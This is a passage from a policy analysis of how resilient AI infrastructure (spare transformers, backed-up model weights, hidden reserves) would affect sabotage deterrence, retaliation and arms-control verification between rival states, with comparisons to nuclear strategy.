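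Mazarr, by contrast, recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, which would make a first strike pointless and give both sides less reason to fear one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These proposals are easier to reconcile with the opposing view if the two apply at different times. A recovery plan may discourage an attack once it is finished but encourage one before then. A developer can avoid most of this danger by ordering the spares with the original equipment, so that they arrive before the campus is worth attacking.

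An attacker might also choose a larger target, such as several campuses at once, chip factories, or the public grid. Attacking the grid would cut power to homes and hospitals too. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

The attacker might also target people. Among possible actions, Delaney ranks repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers as more severe than covert sabotage of data centers and less severe than missile strikes. No published evidence shows that any state plans such assassinations, but a recovery plan that protects only equipment would not address them. Trained substitutes would make any one person less critical.

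### What surviving weights change

Destroying the halls delays a project, but if the weights survive, the project could still run the finished model on a few hundred rented racks for urgent research or military work. Three hundred racks would provide less than 5% of the gigawatt campus's computing, which would severely set back research that depends on running many copies of the model at once.

The weights matter most if the attack comes once the developer's AI is visibly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues think a rival would be especially likely to risk war at that point. By then the developer would already have a very capable model, with copies in several places. Mazarr similarly argues that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, so MAIM would give the faster side a veto.

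Protecting model weights from theft could make a rival more likely to use force. Another comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article treats stealing a rival's weights as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is also much less violent than bombing a data center. If a developer reached Security Level 5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, a rival that could no longer steal the model might see force as its only option. Delaney therefore lists stopping short of this level among the policies for people who favour MAIM.

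Deliberately leaving a project open to sabotage would be a strange and risky policy for a developer. Barnett and Scher explain that deterrence by sabotage would require security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and sabotage it. They leave open whether projects would end up at that level. A developer can't easily aim for it, because terrorists can also use a weakness left for a foreign intelligence service if they find it.

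### Time before retaliation

A victim that can recover quickly has less reason to retaliate immediately. If its only large campus will be without power for more than two years, it may feel it must disable the rival's data centers quickly or lose the race, whereas if power will return in two months, it can wait for investigators. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States can usually identify who was behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. Extra weeks to investigate could therefore prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

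The United States has not declared how it would respond to sabotage of its AI infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues recommend working out graduated responses in advance, including sanctions and diplomatic measures. Quick repairs would make a mild response easier to defend if few people had died. After heavy casualties, voters and generals would probably care little about how soon training could resume.

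Faster recovery could also make both sides bolder. The victim would have less to lose in an exchange of strikes. The attacker might expect a mild response to repairable damage, and so be more willing to cause it. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, because nobody has observed a state making this choice about an AI cluster.

### Hidden reserves and agreements

Reserves make it harder to check whether a state is keeping an agreement to limit AI. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage proposes accounting for how companies and countries use most of their computing power and reducing the rest, which Brundage calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. A warehouse of spare accelerators would be easy to miss because it uses little electricity and has none of the large cooling equipment that reveals a working cluster to satellites.

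Inspectors could count the racks in a declared warehouse, but they couldn't prove there was no second warehouse. Sales records would help, because few companies make the most advanced chips. The records would be less useful for tracking chips that were smuggled or that a country made itself.

Spare transformers could also shorten breakout time, which Barnett and Scher define as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If two states agreed to remove the power transformers from their largest campuses, restarting would take about 29 months, but a state with hidden spares could restart in two months. Extra copies of the weights would cause similar trouble for an agreement to delete dangerous models. Barnett and Scher already consider deletion hard to verify, and a good backup plan would make it harder by spreading copies across distant sites and offline drives.

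AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states watching each other's progress, and that this is harder than its authors acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that the inspections they propose would reduce it. Under either view, hidden reserves would add to the problem, because a rival that couldn't tell how much of a cluster would recover, or how soon, might assume a full and fast recovery.

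A developer that keeps the locations of its spares secret could still show the spares to inspectors, but a reserve would become a target if its address leaked. Reserves of transformers and switches are easier to declare than reserves of accelerators, because they add no computing power until someone connects them to a cluster.

### Two nuclear analogies

Many claims about stability come from comparisons with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) places MAIM among proposals that adapt nuclear strategy to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the parallel as a teaching aid and say their case rests on features of AI itself. Even so, supporters and critics of hardening both appeal to the Cold War.

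Supporters of MAIM cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences because they might have undermined nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar understandings not to fortify AI projects. The comparison fits bunkers better than spares, because missile interceptors had one purpose, whereas a spare transformer also shortens ordinary outages. A ban on spares would also be costly and hard to enforce. Barnett and Scher raise the narrower possibility of banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines.

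Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts this logic by making the first strike part of the system. Resilient AI infrastructure would restore some of the old stability by reducing what an attacker gains. But a transformer that survives an attack can only restore the victim's power. It can't punish the attacker as a surviving missile could, so Mazarr's strategy also needs a separate means of retaliation.

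There is much better evidence on how long repairs would take than on how governments would behave. Delivery times, the recovery transformer trial and the strikes of 2026 give some idea of how long an outage would last. For evidence on sabotage, Barnett and Scher cite cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War, but none of these cases involved two nuclear superpowers at peace.
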